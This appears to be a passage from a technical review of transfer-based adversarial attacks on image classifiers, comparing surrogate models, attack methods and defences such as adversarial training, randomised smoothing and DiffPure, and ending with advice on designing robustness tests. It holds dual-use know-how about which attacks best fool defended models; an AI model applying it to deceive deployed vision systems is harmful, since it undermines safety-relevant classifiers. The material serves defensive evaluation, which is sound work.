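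The adversarially trained ResNet-50 is the better of the two surrogates even with resizing. Without resizing, it fooled a ViT 82.3% of the time using only ten gradients, which weakens the case for both ViT surrogates and heavy computation. This figure isn't directly comparable with the benchmark's. Jiang and Chen's ordinary ResNet-50 fooled the ViT 34.9% of the time with plain MI-FGSM, 20 points more than in the benchmark, so their images or target weights were probably easier. But they used the same images and attack for both surrogates, and the adversarially trained one did 47 points better on this target.

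The finding has limits. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels, resizing lowered the scores of two adversarially trained surrogates by 7 to 8 points. It raised an ordinary surrogate's score by at most 4 points, and that gain disappeared when the attack resized the image at every step. On CIFAR-100, the effect was under 1.5 points and its direction was inconsistent. Jiang and Chen also devised a test to predict whether resizing will help, based on how consistent a surrogate's gradient is around the clean image, but they acknowledge that it has no measured advantage over knowing how the surrogate was trained.

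Resizing is one of OPS's transformations, so OPS might also work less well from an adversarially trained surrogate. Neither paper tests that combination.

### Defended models

The benchmark includes an adversarially trained model and four models with other defences. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the image and takes a vote, which guarantees that changes below a certain size won't alter the result. HGD and NRP are networks that try to clean the image before classification, and DiffPure does the same with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with I-FGSM as an example of a weak attack.

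| Attack | Surrogate | Adversarial training | Randomised smoothing | HGD | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | ResNet-50 | 39.7 | 26.2 | 5.9 | 42.3 | 8.7 |
| PNA with PatchOut | ViT | 42.9 | 32.7 | 37.2 | 51.3 | 25.4 |
| VDC | ViT | 44.7 | 35.1 | 41.6 | 57.9 | 29.6 |
| TGR | ViT | 45.4 | 37.0 | 47.1 | 58.0 | 34.0 |
| ATT | ViT | 45.2 | 36.1 | 49.7 | 60.7 | 33.4 |
| FPR | ViT | 46.4 | 35.4 | 47.0 | 63.0 | 30.9 |
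| LL2S | ViT | 44.5 | 40.8 | 70.7 | 75.2 | 57.4 |
| OPS | ResNet-50 | 60.9 | 69.4 | 98.1 | 92.5 | 88.9 |
| DRA | ResNet-50 | 70.8 | 85.7 | 93.2 | 86.4 | 75.3 |

Almost every weak attack in the benchmark scores about 40% on the adversarially trained model. Most of these are probably images that the model gets wrong without any attack. LL2S's 44.5% therefore doesn't mean that it defeats the defence nearly half the time. If $b$ is the weak-attack rate and $s$ the attack's own rate, a rough measure of what it adds is

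$$\frac{s - b}{100 - b}$$

With $b = 39.7$, this is 8% for LL2S, 11% for FPR and 35% for OPS. DRA reaches 52%, but it fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients follow the distribution of real images, so it is more like a change of surrogate than a change of attack.

LL2S scores slightly below VDC, TGR, ATT and FPR on this model, but 12 to 23 points above them on the models that clean the image first. An attack's success on ordinary models or against one kind of defence is a poor predictor of its success against another kind. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, TIM, which blurs the gradient, does worse than MI-FGSM on Swin (19.0% compared with 28.1%) but much better against DiffPure (32.3% compared with 13.3%).

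The label "adversarially trained" also covers models that differ greatly in robustness. At its heaviest setting, OPS with ResNet-18 as the surrogate fooled three Inception-type networks 95.5 to 97.8% of the time, although their training had included adversarial examples made on other models. It fooled two ResNet-50s trained on adversarial examples made against themselves only 61.2% and 52.2% of the time. ATT's average of 58.3% on three defended CNNs in Ming and colleagues' paper can't be compared with its 45.2% here unless we know which kind of model each figure describes.

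Weak defences can also inflate an average. Ren and colleagues report that FPR averages 70.8% success across five defences, 24 points more than MI-FGSM. Two of the five are JPEG compression and colour-depth reduction, against which FPR succeeds 84.5% and 88.4% of the time, about as often as on undefended models. On the adversarially trained model, its lead is only 6.8 points.

### What a robustness test should include

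To test a classifier against transfer attacks, a defender should vary the surrogate before adding more attacks. A reasonable set includes a CNN, a ViT and an adversarially trained network, with at least one model from the target's own family. The adversarially trained surrogate needs a run without resizing because, as Jiang and Chen point out, resizing weakens the attack, which makes the target look more robust than it is.

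On those surrogates, the test should include attacks that use little computation and one that uses much more. BPA on the CNN and ATT on the ViT show what an attacker can do with ten gradients per image, and OPS shows what an attacker can do with more time. The test should also include LL2S, the strongest ViT-specific attack. MI-FGSM is a useful baseline, but resisting it alone is weak evidence of robustness. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the computation each attack uses, and the simplest measure is the number of gradients per image.

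The report should give the error rate on clean images, or count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack. Otherwise, the model's existing errors count as attack successes, which makes a poor classifier look vulnerable and a small real gain look large. The report should list results for each surrogate and target separately and exclude white-box scores from any average. For a defended model, it should also include results for the same attacks on that model without its defence, to show how much the defence contributes.

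Wang and colleagues recommend saving each adversarial image as a PNG or JPEG and loading it again before testing it. Researchers often test images as unrounded numbers, but a real attacker usually has to send a file. Wang and colleagues also note that the version of the pretrained weights matters, because newer weights for the common ResNets come from stronger training and are harder to fool.

If one particular wrong label would be dangerous, the defender needs a separate test for targeted attacks, because the methods rank differently on them. With 300 steps from ResNet-50, L2T made the ViT output the chosen label 41.5% of the time, compared with 13.0% for OPS. All these attacks work without any access to the target, so a good result doesn't show whether the model would withstand an attacker who can query or download it. Testing for that requires query-based and white-box attacks on the model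 itself.
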